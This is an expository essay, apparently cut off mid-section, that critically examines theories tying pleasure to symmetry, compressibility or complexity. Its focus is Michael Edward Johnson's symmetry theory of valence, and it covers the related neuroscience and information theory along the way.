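# Whether pleasure tracks simplicity, compression or complexity

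## Valence, simplicity and complexity: what the words mean

Valence is how good or bad an experience feels, from pleasant through neutral to unpleasant. Some theories of what determines valence are mathematical. In one group of theories, an experience feels good to the degree that something about it is simple, symmetrical or easy to compress. Other theories tie reward to complexity, to surprise, or to finding a shorter description of something that had looked complicated.

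Everyday examples support more than one of these ideas. The tones of a major chord have frequencies in the ratio 4:5:6, and most people who grew up with Western music find the chord pleasant. Mathematicians call a proof elegant when it gets a large result out of a few lines. But a blank wall is a problem for the view that simplicity feels good, because it is simpler than any chord or proof and dull to look at. Television static is a similar problem for the view that people like complexity, because nobody chooses to watch it. Much of the disagreement arises because "simple", "complex" and "feels good" each have several senses.

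### Valence, wanting and interest

Carruthers (2023), in *On Valence*, draws on the science of emotion to distinguish valence from other parts of an emotion. When a person meets a bear in the forest, the brain appraises the bear as dangerous, and this appraisal causes a racing heart, an urge to run, and the unpleasantness of the fear. Only the unpleasantness is valence. The urge and the unpleasantness share a cause, but neither has to cause the other, so how strongly something moves an animal to act does not directly measure how pleasant or unpleasant that thing feels. Carruthers also allows unconscious states to have valence. For example, a holiday memory can have a positive charge before it becomes conscious, and the charge helps bring it into awareness. The theories of simplicity concern felt experience, so "valence" here refers only to felt pleasantness or unpleasantness.

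Philosophers have long disputed whether all pleasant experiences share one quality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Pleasure* (2005) recounts that Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, looked for a constant feeling in his own pleasures and failed to find one. According to Carruthers, largely distinct brain networks process positive and negative valence, which suggests two different magnitudes that a mind can compare rather than a single scale with zero in the middle. A theory on which a single number determines valence has to assume more unity than this suggests. Behavioural evidence gives such a theory some support. In *Report on Candidate Computational Indicators for Conscious Valenced Experience*, Campero (2024) lists commensurability among the features that researchers ascribe to valence, and cites studies in which animals accept one bad state to avoid a worse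 one.

Valence is separate from the value of a whole life. "Happiness" in its older use means overall good fortune or success, and a person can be happy in this sense while feeling miserable for an afternoon. One form of hedonism is the claim that pleasure and pain account for all value. Someone could reject that claim and still accept that symmetry makes experiences pleasant.

Wanting is easy to mistake for valence, and neuroscientists did so for years. In the 1980s most of them thought dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, carried pleasure, partly because animals on dopamine-blocking drugs gradually stopped working for food. In *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation*, Berridge (2018) recalls believing this too. His group then measured pleasure in rats without requiring them to pursue food, by putting a sweet solution in their mouths and watching their faces. Rats, like human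 infants, lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones.

Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe rats in which a toxin had removed 98 to 99 per cent of the dopamine from two brain regions that matter for reward. The rats never voluntarily ate, drank or pursued anything, but their faces still showed a normal reaction to sugar. When an electrode stimulated the dopamine system, rats ate eagerly but showed no extra enjoyment. Berridge calls the motivation to pursue a reward "wanting" and the pleasure reaction "liking". He keeps the quotation marks to show that he means brain processes that can occur with or without conscious feeling.

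Rats cannot report what they feel, so the human evidence matters. Parkinson's patients, who have lost much of their dopamine, give normal ratings to chocolate and vanilla milkshakes even when they are apathetic about getting them. Not everyone accepts that this separates wanting from enjoyment. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* presents Rolls's theory that a single specification of a goal, genetic or learned, explains both the effort to obtain a reward and the emotion when it arrives. Even if Rolls is right about the common origin, effort and enjoyment are still two responses, and an experiment that records how hard someone works for a reward measures only the effort.

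Interest is the urge to keep attending to something or exploring it. It often comes with pleasure, but Carruthers gives the counterexample of a gruesome accident, which people cannot stop looking at even though they find it horrible the whole time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry retells an example from Buddhist commentary, in which a hot and weary traveller in the desert feels joyful interest when he hears of a pool in a shady wood and then sees it, and feels restful pleasure only later, when he reaches the water.

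Since Daniel Berlyne's work, psychologists of art have drawn a similar distinction between what pleases and what holds attention. *Measuring aesthetic emotions* traces it through several later accounts. But *Aesthetic Emotions and Aesthetic People* objects that most research on art has asked only how much people liked a work. Other experiments record how long people look. Looking time is evidence about interest, so using it in a theory of valence requires a further argument.

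### Entropy, Kolmogorov complexity and compressibility

Claude Shannon introduced entropy in 1948 as a measure of uncertainty about what a source will produce. An outcome with probability $p$ has a surprise of $\log_2(1/p)$ bits: none if the outcome was certain, three if it had one chance in eight. Entropy is the average surprise,

$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}.$$

Bédard (2025), in *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory*, describes a race among eight horses. One has a 1/2 chance of winning, the next three have chances of 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and the last four have 1/64 each. If the code names for the horses are all the same length, reporting the winner takes three bits. If likelier winners get shorter names, from one bit for the favourite to six bits for each of the last four, it takes two bits on average. This equals the entropy, and no code that a receiver can decode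 without ambiguity has a lower average.

Entropy is defined for a source with known probabilities, but often we have only a single object, such as one melody or one brain recording. Kolmogorov complexity, which Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s, applies to single objects. It is the length of the shortest program that outputs the object and then halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, give the example of ten thousand ones in a row, which a one-line loop can print. Compressibility is how far a description can shrink without losing information, so the ten thousand ones are highly compressible.

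Three 64-bit strings show how the measures behave. The first is all zeros, the second repeats 01 thirty-two times, and the third records 64 tosses of a fair coin.

| | All zeros | 01 repeated | Coin flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy per bit, from single-bit counts | 0 | 1 | close to 1 |
| Entropy per pair, from counts of two-bit blocks | 0 | 0 | close to 2 |
| Shortest program | "print 0, 64 times" | "print 01, 32 times" | almost certainly about as long as the string |
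| Compressibility | high | high | almost none |

The patterned string and the noise have about the same entropy when bits are counted singly, because each has about as many ones as zeros. The regularity appears only when bits are counted in blocks of two, as *A Decomposition Method for Global Evaluation of Shannon Entropy and Local Estimations* (2016) points out for this same pattern. An entropy calculated from frequencies therefore depends on the block size.

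Kolmogorov complexity separates the patterned string from the noise without any such choice, though noise scores highest on both measures. The coin-flip string almost certainly has no short program. There are $2^{64}$ strings of this length and fewer than $2^{54}$ programs shorter than 54 bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits.

Estimates for shorter strings show the same pattern. *Algorithmic Complexity for Short Binary Strings Applied to Psychology* (2011) compares 010101010101 with 100101110001. Both have the maximum single-bit entropy, but their estimated complexities are 26.99 and 36.06. A third string, 110011011111, has a lower entropy, 0.811, but its estimated complexity of 33.36 is well above that of the alternating string.

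Those figures are larger than twelve, the length of the strings, because the choice of programming language can shift every value by up to a constant. For short strings, the constant can outweigh everything else. Grünwald and Vitányi warn that the exact complexity of one particular string means little, and that the theory properly concerns how complexity grows as strings get longer. The 64-bit example would therefore be more reliable with 64 million bits. No program can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, so in practice people run a compressor such as gzip and use the length of its output as an estimate. That estimate can be far too high if the data have a pattern that the compressor does not look for.

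Static has very high entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, and a blank wall has very little of either, so if pleasure simply rose or fell with these measures, one of the two would be among the most pleasant things to look at. Part of the trouble is that in ordinary speech a "complex" thing has a lot of structure, and noise has hardly any. Kolmogorov dealt with this by splitting the description of an object into a part that states its regularities and a part that fills in random detail. Grünwald and Vitányi treat the size of the first part as the amount of meaningful information. For a long series of coin flips, the whole description is long but the first part is nearly empty. A theorist who claims that people enjoy complexity probably means something closer to this quantity than to entropy or Kolmogorov complexity.

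### Symmetry

A symmetry of an object is a transformation that leaves it unchanged, and the object's symmetry group is the set of all such transformations. A square has eight symmetries. Four are turns by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and four are flips across the vertical midline, the horizontal midline and the two diagonals. Doing any two in succession has the same effect as doing one of the eight, and each has one that undoes it, which is why mathematicians call the set a group. A rectangle with unequal sides has four symmetries. A circle has infinitely many, since a turn through any angle leaves it unchanged.

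Symmetry makes an object compressible because one part determines the rest. Suppose the 64 bits are black and white tiles in an eight-by-eight grid. If the pattern has all eight symmetries of the square, ten tiles in a triangular wedge determine the other 54, so the description needs only ten bits plus the rule for copying them. Ruffini (2009) states more generally in *Reality as simplicity* that data with symmetries or unchanging quantities are not random and can be compressed. *Correlation of Automorphism Group Size and Topological Properties with Program-size Complexity Evaluations* (2013) tested this on graphs, which are networks of points and links. Among connected regular graphs with twenty points, those with larger symmetry groups tended to have lower estimated complexity.

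Low complexity does not imply many symmetries. The same study found several graphs with few symmetries and low complexity. The patterned string is another example. Written into the grid row by row, it makes vertical stripes, which keep only two of the square's eight symmetries: the turn through 0 degrees and the flip from top to bottom. It is still very easy to compress. The digits of pi are a stronger example. They look random, and no obvious flip or shift maps them onto themselves. Yet a program of fixed size can print as many of them as requested, so the complexity of the first $n$ digits grows only with the logarithm of $n$.

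How much symmetry pi has depends, though, on which transformations count. Banerjee (2026), in *A Geometric Coding Theorem*, considers computable rearrangements of the whole set of binary strings, including very strange ones. A string can be identified by a rearrangement that leaves only that string in place. If the group of permitted rearrangements is rich enough, the shortest such description is as long as the string's Kolmogorov complexity, to within a constant. Banerjee credits this result to Trejo, Kreinovich and Longpré. Under such a broad definition, even the digits of pi have a short description by symmetry, and "symmetrical" means the same as "compressible". Symmetry is a much narrower property if only the square's eight transformations count, so anyone who claims that symmetry feels good has to say which transformations they mean.

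### Whose complexity, and whether its level or its change matters

The claim that simple things feel good could refer to a simple stimulus, such as a sound wave, a picture or a written proof, or to a simple encoding of that stimulus by the observer. The encoding depends on what the observer already knows. Mathematicians write $K(x|y)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$ when given $y$ as input. If $y$ is a lifetime of hearing tonal music, a familiar cadence takes very few bits to encode, and a listener without that history would need more. Ruffini thinks of the brain as a compressor in this sense, which builds models that shorten the stream of sensory input.

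A third candidate is the brain state, whose electrical activity researchers can record and run through a compression program. The last is the experience itself, if experiences have a mathematical description. Michael Edward Johnson's hypothesis, the symmetry theory of valence, is about the experience.

These four can differ in how simple they are. The wall is a simple stimulus, but the person in front of it may be restless and planning dinner, in which case neither the brain state nor the experience need be simple. Static is almost incompressible as a signal, but an observer who registers it only as "static" has a very short encoding of it that discards the detail. A finding that people prefer symmetrical pictures is therefore not yet evidence that pleasant brain states are symmetrical.

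Theories also differ over whether pleasure depends on the level of simplicity or on its change. A listener who catches the rule behind a puzzling rhythm can encode the rhythm in fewer bits than a minute earlier. On the hundredth hearing the rhythm is just as compressible, but there are no more bits to save. If pleasure depends on the level, the hundredth hearing should be at least as pleasant as the moment of discovery. If it depends on compression progress, the reduction in bits, the hundredth hearing should give no pleasure, and the blank wall is dull because there is nothing left to learn about it.

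Research on learning has a similar pair of quantities. On Carruthers's account, an animal that eats an apple gets some amount of pleasure, and its brain also registers whether that amount was more or less than expected. The difference is an error signal, which adjusts the value the animal will attach to apples in future. An apple that is exactly as good as expected gives pleasure but no error signal, so a record of the error signals alone would miss that pleasure.

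## The symmetry theory of valence and the argument for it

Michael Edward Johnson's symmetry theory of valence holds that the pleasantness of an experience depends on how symmetrical the experience itself is. In his short book *Principia Qualia* (2016), Johnson seeks a law that holds for any conscious being. The Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a non-profit he co-founded two years later, explains in its online summary of the book, *PrincipiaQualia*, why he thinks neuroscience has not supplied one. Researchers know that some brain regions contribute much more to pleasure than others, but in Johnson's view they have no idea what makes a region a pleasure centre.

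In outline, the argument runs like this:

1. For every experience there is a mathematical object that matches it exactly.
2. This object has a rich structure.
3. Valence is a real and measurable feature of experiences.
4. So some property of the object corresponds to valence, and a concise formula should pick it out.
5. Any distinction we can draw between features of experience also applies to the matching properties of the object.
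6. Valence is global, simple, atomic and intuitively important.
7. So the matching property is global, simple, atomic and intuitively important.
8. Evidence from neuroscience, introspection, evolution and physics suggests that the property involves regularity or harmony.
9. Symmetry fits this description better than any other property does.
10. So an experience is pleasant to the degree that its object is symmetrical.

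Johnson assumes steps 1 to 3 and defends each briefly. He supports step 6 mostly by introspection and brings in evidence at step 8. He never states step 9 outright, but the conclusion depends on it. He concedes that the evidence does not let him deduce which property valence is, but he thinks it narrows the search and points towards symmetry. QRI's *The Symmetry Theory of Valence 2020 Overview* approvingly calls the case a "skeleton of an argument".

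### The three principles

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the redness of a tomato. Johnson's first principle, Qualia Formalism, is that every experience has a mathematical object isomorphic to it, meaning that the parts of the two match one to one and stand in the same relations. For example, orange looks like something between red and yellow, and it lies between them on a circle of hues. Johnson supposes that a far larger object could represent everything a person feels at one moment in the same way.

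The second principle, Qualia Structuralism, is that this object has a rich structure. An experience seems to be one connected whole, so Johnson thinks the object has at least a topology, a structure of connections. He proposes more speculatively that it also has distances, partly because colours combine as vectors do and partly because we perceive space geometrically. The theory needs some kind of structure because a collection of points with no relations between them is the same after any shuffle, so its symmetry would depend only on the number of points.

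The third principle, Valence Realism, is that valence is a definite feature of conscious states and that we can in principle assign it a value. From the three principles, Johnson expects a concise equation for valence rather than an endless table listing the value for each experience. The principles do imply that some property matches valence, but not that this property is concise, although scientists often make the same assumption.

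He defends the principles by asking what would follow if each were false. If formalism were false, consciousness would be impossible to quantify, which he thinks the history of science makes unlikely. If experience had no structure, nobody could generalise about it, yet people predict fairly well how things will feel. If valence were not real, we could say little about ethics, yet people behave as if some experiences are better than others.

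The argument for structure is the best of these. The argument for formalism doesn't establish all that Johnson needs, because we could measure many aspects of experience, such as how loud a sound seems, even if no single mathematical object captured all of it. A claim of isomorphism also has no definite meaning until someone specifies the structure of experience, because an isomorphism holds between two structures. Kleiner and Ludwig (2024), in *What is a mathematical structure of conscious experience?*, found that the field still lacked an explicit definition of such a structure, and proposed one.

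It would be inconvenient for ethics if Johnson were wrong about valence, but that isn't evidence that he is right. People's choices are some evidence, but they reflect wanting as well as enjoyment, and one can occur without the other, as in Berridge's rats. Someone could also choose consistently between experiences by weighing several magnitudes, without any single quantity determining the choice.

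### What Johnson takes from integrated information theory

The idea of a matching object comes from integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced in 2004. The theory starts from the claim that experience exists and has five essential properties (Phillips and Tsuchiya, 2024, *Towards a (meta-)mathematical theory of consciousness*). Roughly, an experience exists for the one who has it, and is specific, unified, definite in its borders and structured inside. Tononi turns each property into a requirement on physical systems. For example, if experience is unified, the parts of a conscious system must affect one another so much that dividing the system would destroy something.

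Integrated information, written Φ, measures how much information a system would lose if it were divided. For example, suppose each of two switches copies the other's last position. If the link between them is cut, the pair's present state no longer determines its next one. If each switch copies its own last position instead, a cut between them changes nothing and Φ is zero. A larger system can be cut in many ways, and Φ is roughly the loss from the least damaging cut.

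Besides this number, the calculation yields a structure that records how the parts of the system, alone and in groups, constrain its past and future. Tononi takes the number to be the amount of consciousness and the structure to be what the experience is like. Johnson's theory is about the structure. If the structure matches the experience, some feature of it must correspond to how pleasant the experience is.

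But he does not trust the mathematics. He repeats Virgil Griffith's complaints that nobody had formally derived Φ from the theory's postulates and that the formula changed with each revision. He also cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that by Tononi's formula an expander graph, a simple kind of network, could be much more conscious than a human brain. And he thinks it is unclear which physical facts the calculation should use, since a map of which neurons are firing may leave out something that matters.

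So Johnson keeps the aim of constructing a matching object but leaves open how to construct it. Aaronson's objection doesn't apply to his theory, because the theory doesn't depend on Tononi's formula, but he has no replacement for the formula. Nobody can yet write down the object for a single human experience and check how symmetrical it is, and Johnson agrees that the theory and data needed to do this are a long way off.

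### Four filters

Since he cannot inspect the object, Johnson tries to work out what kind of property valence would be, using four distinctions. A feature of experience can be local, like a patch of green, or global, like a mood. It can also be simple or complex, atomic or composed of other features, and intuitively important or trivial. He classes valence as global, simple, atomic and important. Because the object is isomorphic to the experience, he argues, the corresponding mathematical property must have the same four characteristics.

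QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence*, the institute's current account, argues that valence is global. Someone may enjoy a catchy song and enjoy working on a hard problem, but not enjoy both at once. If pleasantness belonged to each activity separately, the two together should be better than either. The example shows that the parts interact, but not that valence has no parts. When a person with a sore foot enjoys a film, the unpleasantness seems to be in the foot and the pleasure somewhere else. The overall valence may be a composite of the two.

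The step from experience to mathematics is also less secure than Johnson suggests. An isomorphism preserves relations between parts, so it could preserve a feature's dependence on the whole. Importance is harder to preserve, because the fact that pain matters to the person who has it does not imply that mathematicians would find the corresponding property interesting. Simplicity, like Kolmogorov complexity, depends on the language used for the description.

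Even if all four filters work, symmetry is not the only property that passes. An object's number of dimensions and its overall size are also global, simple and important in mathematics. An even plainer candidate is a single number for how pleasant the experience is, if the object includes one alongside its numbers for colour, pitch and so on. That number could describe the whole experience, and it would need no complicated formula, have no parts and matter a great deal. Johnson could answer that this only restates what he wants to explain, but the filters cannot exclude the possibility that valence is a basic quantity, as electric charge seems to be in physics.

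Symmetry might also be a feature of experience in general. The preprint *Principal bundle geometry of qualia* proposes that symmetry organises the geometry of all felt qualities. If so, finding symmetry in the structure of an experience would not by itself identify what makes it pleasant.

### The other heuristics

The four filters are the first of six heuristics that Johnson uses to narrow the search. The others have to provide the reasons for favouring symmetry over its competitors.

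Johnson's second heuristic comes from neuroscience: pain is easy to cause and involves many brain regions, while pleasure is harder to produce and depends on more specialised ones. Johnson thinks this fits his theory because symmetrical states take coordination. There are far more ways to disturb a pattern than to complete it. But most disturbances produce disorder, which on his theory feels neutral rather than painful. To explain why pain is still easy to cause, he proposes that pain receptors and the regions that process their signals sit at critical points in the brain's networks, where they can very efficiently make large changes to its symmetry. That may be true, but it is an addition to the theory, and evolution offers a simpler explanation, since an animal can be injured almost anywhere on its body.

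The third heuristic, drawn from introspection, is that extremely pleasant and extremely unpleasant states both tend to contain little information. This counts against the cruder view that an experience feels good to the degree that it is compressible. If agony and bliss both contain little information, both should be highly compressible, so something other than compressibility has to distinguish them.

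For the fourth, Johnson looks at theories of how the brain computes. Paul Smolensky modelled language processing as a search for the most harmonious interpretation of the input, and Karl Friston argues that brains minimise free energy, an upper bound on surprise. Johnson also points to the brain's many rhythms. This makes it plausible that brains favour regular states. But all day long the brain settles on simple interpretations of what the eyes see, mostly without noticeable pleasure, so efficient processing and feeling good may be different things.

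The sixth heuristic is that highly symmetrical theories have been remarkably successful in physics, which Johnson suggests makes symmetry a good guess for valence too. But most of the symmetry that physicists value belongs to laws, not to particular states. For example, gravity works the same way in every direction, yet the planets of the solar system all orbit in nearly one plane. Johnson's theory says that valence is a symmetry of a particular state, so the success of symmetrical laws only weakly supports it.

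### Pleasures that evolution would not predict

Johnson calls his fifth heuristic the Non-adaptedness Principle. Evolution shaped the brain, so we would expect a stimulus to be pleasant to the extent that seeking it out helped our ancestors survive and reproduce. Food and sex fit this expectation, so we can learn little from them about what pleasure is. If something is much more pleasant than we would expect from evolution, its pleasantness may come from the nature of valence itself.

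Johnson gives examples of experiences that feel better or worse than their effect on survival would suggest. People enjoy elegant proofs in abstract mathematics, about objects that no ancestor ever encountered. They also enjoy music, even apart from lyrics, performance and social bonding, and flow, the state of complete absorption in a task. Confusion and cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs, feel worse than their effect on survival would suggest. Johnson also observes that two favourite songs played at once sound much worse than either alone. He thinks the pleasant cases share an order or harmony that the unpleasant cases lack.

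The most original part of the argument is the idea that pleasures evolution would not predict are clues to the nature of valence. The reasoning is sound in outline, since a device's unintended behaviour can reveal what it is made of. But it is hard to know what evolution would predict. Saccharin supplies no energy and still tastes sweet, because it activates receptors that evolved to detect sugar. By this principle, the pleasure of saccharin should be a clue to the nature of valence, but it is only a clue to how sweetness receptors work.

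Mathematics may be a similar case. Ancestors who enjoyed finding patterns would have learned faster, and a general taste for patterns would extend to theorems. Johnson grants that it may have been adaptive to enjoy compressing complexity, and adds that the pleasure still has to consist in something. He is right, but it does not follow that the pleasure consists in symmetry. If mathematicians enjoy the moment when a messy problem becomes simple, their pleasure supports a theory of compression progress at least as well. The examples are also selective. Many people enjoy chilli, horror films and sad songs, which do not obviously have more harmony than the alternatives.

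### The hypothesis and its three kinds of valence

Johnson's hypothesis is that, given an object isomorphic to a system's qualia, the object's symmetry corresponds to how pleasant it is to be that system. He also needs to distinguish unpleasant experiences from neutral ones, since both are short of symmetry. He does it this way:

| Valence | Property of the object | Johnson's example |
|---|---|---|
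| Pleasant | Symmetry | A major chord |
| Unpleasant | Antisymmetry | Nails on a chalkboard |
| Neutral | Asymmetry | White noise |

White noise has no pattern to spoil, while a screech seems to have patterns that clash. But the standard mathematical meaning of antisymmetry does not fit this use of the word. A curve is antisymmetric about a point if reflecting it there reverses its sign, as with a sine wave at zero. The same wave is symmetric about a point a quarter of a cycle away. A pure tone therefore has both properties, depending on the point of reflection. Half of an antisymmetric curve also determines the other half, just as half of a symmetric curve does.

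Johnson presumably uses "antisymmetry" to mean something closer to interference between patterns. He thought that measures of symmetry could extend to antisymmetry, but he declined to develop the negative side because he worried that research on formalising pain could be dangerous. The theory's account of suffering therefore lacks a definition. Not all later summaries keep the three-way division. Closer To Truth's *QRI’s State-Space, Qualia Formalism, Valence Realism* pairs unpleasantness with asymmetry, which the book treats as neutral.

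### Taylor's objection about levels

Jessica Taylor, who reviewed the book, thinks Johnson moves too quickly from physics to feeling. He wants to build a theory of consciousness up from physics because he sees no reason why everyday psychological concepts should correspond neatly to what happens at the lowest level. Taylor argues that without a neat correspondence, a theory that starts from physics will also struggle to predict what people feel. It would have to explain how physical facts produce chemical ones, and so on up through neuroscience and psychology. Johnson goes straight from symmetry in physical systems to symmetry in experience, which Taylor says would make a uniform rock count as happy.

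The rock example is not quite a fair objection to the hypothesis as Johnson states it. Symmetry matters only in an object that describes an experience, and if a rock has no experience, it has no such object. The example does count against using physical symmetry as a proxy, which Johnson has to rely on when he proposes experiments. He suggests controlling for the degree of consciousness, but that requires a measure of consciousness, and he has already criticized the leading one.

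Johnson replied that the levels are a reason for optimism about his theory, because symmetry often appears at several scales at once. A theory that starts from physics could then extend to experience. In 2016 he had similarly assumed that symmetry is a "more-or-less fractal property" that should be visible even in imperfect measurements of a small part of the brain.

Symmetry sometimes carries over from one scale to another. The six-fold arrangement of water molecules in ice gives snowflakes their six arms. But the pixels of a television screen form a regular grid whether or not the picture on it is symmetrical. To answer Taylor, Johnson would have to show that symmetry carries over in brains as it does in snowflakes, which is part of the missing theory she was asking for.

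Johnson's proposed experiments depend on the same assumption. One would test whether pleasant brain states are more compressible. Another would use weak magnetic pulses to stimulate the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, at frequencies in whole-number ratios, such as 1, 2, 4, 6 and 8 cycles a second. He predicts that this will feel much better than stimulation at slightly mismatched frequencies, such as 1.01, 2.01 and 3.98. A positive result would be striking, because few other theories give any reason to expect it. A failure would be harder to interpret, since Johnson could say that the stimulation didn't produce the rhythm in the part of the brain, or at the level of description, that matters.

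### The 2023 paper and QRI's present version

After leaving QRI, Johnson published a shorter paper, *Qualia Formalism and a Symmetry Theory of Valence*, in 2023. QRI describes it as mainly an abridgement of the book. Johnson considers it narrower in ambition, with better proposed tests and a clearer explanation of why he borrows symmetry from physics. The hypothesis is now about the symmetry of an "information geometry of mind". In mathematics, information geometry treats probability distributions as points in a space and defines distances between them, so the phrase suggests a more specific kind of object than the book did. Johnson also adopts the size of the symmetry group as the standard measure of symmetry, but admits that calculating it exactly may be impossible for the foreseeable future.

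QRI still holds all three principles and now presents the theory as an exact law of nature for every conscious system. It adds the assumptions that consciousness is a fundamental feature of the universe and that the laws of physics fully describe its causal behaviour. It also divides the remaining work into finding two functions. Let $D$ be the possible recordings of a brain and $S$ the possible moments of consciousness. The first function, $\mathcal{C}: D \to S$, turns a recording into the object that describes the experience. The second, an interpreter $\mathcal{I}$, extracts features such as valence from that object. The symmetry theory then claims that the valence given by $\mathcal{I}$ corresponds to the object's symmetry.

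The theory depends heavily on $\mathcal{C}$, which nobody has. QRI acknowledges that infinitely many pairs of functions would give the same readings through different objects, and that the theory would be ill-defined if the choice between them were arbitrary. It hopes that the right physical description of the brain will be the object, or that researchers can prefer the pair with the simplest $\mathcal{C}$. Until someone settles this, the theory's claim to have no exceptions puts it at little risk of refutation. A miserable person with a very symmetrical object would refute it, but no one can identify such a person without $\mathcal{C}$.

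In Qualia Computing's *On Dark Rooms, Jhanas, Ecstasy, and the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021), QRI's president, Andrés Gómez-Emilsson, recalls being very sceptical of the theory at first and coming to accept it after thinking it through for about three years, partly in light of meditation and other intensely pleasant states. He believes that very few people outside QRI understand the theory, and that a wide enough range of experience makes its fit seem obvious. Such experiences may well have given him evidence that others lack. But someone who spends years thinking about symmetry is also likely to describe intense states in those terms, so reports from people who had never heard of the theory would be more convincing.

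His more recent work concerns cessations, moments in deep meditation or under the psychedelic 5-MeO-DMT when consciousness seems to stop and then return. Closer To Truth quotes his proposal that experience becomes very simple as a cessation approaches, so its low information content may be a proxy for its symmetry, which nobody can measure directly. If people reliably felt better as their experience became simpler, that would fit the theory, but it would equally fit the view that relief from effort and worry feels good. Low information content also could not be a proxy for pleasantness in general, since Johnson's third heuristic is that the worst experiences are sparse too.

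## How symmetry would be measured, and whether the measure is well defined

If pleasantness is symmetry, there must be a way to tell which of two experiences is more symmetrical. Johnson prefers to count an object's symmetries, and he accepts compressibility as a substitute. QRI has also developed a method for estimating how much the brain's rhythms clash. These measures can give conflicting results even for a pattern of dots.

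### Counting symmetries

The size of the symmetry group is easy to find for simple shapes. Counting reflections, a square has eight symmetries and a cube has 48. Johnson does not know even roughly how many symmetries the object that matches a human experience would have. In a passage from his 2023 paper that QRI quotes, he describes two opposing effects that occur as an object gets larger.

Adding points tends to destroy symmetries, because a single point out of position can break them. For example, if we add one dot to a square, away from the midlines and diagonals, the only symmetry left is the trivial one of not moving the figure. But more points also tend to mean more dimensions, which allow more transformations. The $n$-dimensional version of a cube has $2^n \times n!$ symmetries, which is 384 in four dimensions and about 3.7 billion in ten. Johnson thinks human minds probably have very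 many dimensions, and says it is unclear which effect is stronger there.

Most high-dimensional objects probably have only the trivial symmetry, which leaves every point where it is. Extra dimensions raise the number of symmetries an object could have, but its parts still have to be in exactly the right places. A ten-dimensional cube has about 3.7 billion symmetries, and if one of its 1,024 corners moves slightly in a typical direction, all but the trivial one disappear. Mathematicians have also proved that almost all large networks have only the trivial symmetry. If the objects that match experiences are at all irregular, an exact count would be one for pleasant and unpleasant experiences alike.

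A usable measure would therefore have to give credit for near symmetry. Johnson suggests cost functions as one option. Such a function might add up how far the points would have to move to make the object symmetrical. The definition of a symmetry group does not settle how to weigh one large displacement against many small ones, or two exact symmetries against fifty approximate ones, so someone would have to decide.

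### Compressibility and the flawed lattice

Compressibility handles small flaws better, since describing a flaw takes only a few extra bits. It is an imperfect substitute for symmetry, because a short program can generate the digits of pi, which have no obvious symmetry. Unpleasant experiences pose a worse problem.

In a 2020 talk for QRI, Gómez-Emilsson predicts that some of the worst experiences are almost perfectly symmetrical. His example is a bad 5-MeO-DMT experience, which he pictures as a very regular lattice with a few faults that cause profound dissonance. He expects an experience resembling pure noise to feel neutral. We can compare the measures on three arrangements of 64 dots: a perfect eight-by-eight grid, the same grid with one dot (not on a diagonal) slightly out of place, and a random scatter.

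| | Perfect grid | Grid with one dot out of place | Random scatter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of symmetries | 8 | 1 | 1 |
| Length of description | short | slightly longer | long |
| Valence, on Gómez-Emilsson's picture | very pleasant | very unpleasant | neutral |

Counting symmetries ranks the very unpleasant state level with the neutral one, while compressibility ranks it close to the very pleasant one. Neither measure gives the order the theory requires. We could combine them by calling an experience unpleasant if it is compressible but has few symmetries. But then an object like the digits of pi, which is compressible for reasons other than symmetry, would count as very unpleasant.

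So Johnson's proposed test of compressibility might separate pleasant brain states from neutral ones, but not from painful ones.

### Dissonance between brain rhythms

QRI's method is meant to distinguish these cases by estimating consonance, dissonance and noise separately. It builds on work by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy, who uses a map of the brain's wiring to calculate a set of patterns similar to the natural vibrations of a guitar string. She describes the activity in a brain scan as a sum of these patterns, each with its own strength.

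Gómez-Emilsson proposed scoring how consonant or dissonant each pair of these harmonics is and adding up the scores, with stronger harmonics counting for more. He expects very pleasant states to have strong harmonics that are consonant with one another. Synchrony alone would not be enough. If half the channels in a recording followed one frequency and the other half a slightly different one, average coherence would be high, but he thinks the result might be as dissonant as possible.

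A repeating signal is symmetric in the sense that it stays the same when shifted in time by one full period. Rhythms of 2 and 3 cycles a second, played together, repeat every second. Rhythms of 2 and 3.001 cycles a second take 1,000 seconds to repeat, although the two combinations are almost identical for the first minute. QRI acknowledges that every simple ratio has complicated ratios arbitrarily close to it, so a score based on ratios can change sharply when the frequencies barely change. Counting symmetries doesn't solve the problem, because if both combinations went on for ever, each would have infinitely many shifts that leave it unchanged.

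Smoother measures exist for musical sounds. They score how much nearby frequencies interfere, so a tiny change in frequency changes the score only slightly. But how close two frequencies must be to sound rough depends on the inner ear. QRI would need another basis for choosing that range for brain harmonics, and the choice would affect which states counted as dissonant.

Johnson concedes that Atasoy's technique depends on a chain of inferences about scans and brain structure, and that conclusions about consciousness require even more. So a failed test might only mean that the proxy is bad. In the QRI talk, Gómez-Emilsson says that finding consonance in pleasant states would validate the theory, but that not finding it would not invalidate the theory, because symmetry can appear in many ways. A result can strongly support a theory if found, yet barely count against it if absent, only when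 the result is unlikely even if the theory is true. But Gómez-Emilsson expects to find consonance, so its absence should count against the theory.

### The isomorphism objection

In an online discussion of the theory, one commenter argued that even if we had an object and a good measure of its symmetry, the answer would depend on which object we had chosen, since many different objects can match the same experiences.

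His example supposes that every possible experience matches a flat shape, and that contentment matches a square. A transformation called a shear then slides the upper part of every shape to the right and the lower part to the left, in proportion to the distance from the horizontal axis. It sends the point $(x, y)$ to $(x+y, y)$. Each point of a new shape corresponds to exactly one point of the old shape. But a square with corners at $(1,1)$, $(-1,1)$, $(-1,-1)$ and $(1,-1)$ becomes a parallelogram with corners at $(2,1)$, $(0,1)$, $(-2,-1)$ and $(0,-1)$. Of the eight rotations and reflections that preserved the square, only the rotations through 0 and 180 degrees preserve the parallelogram.

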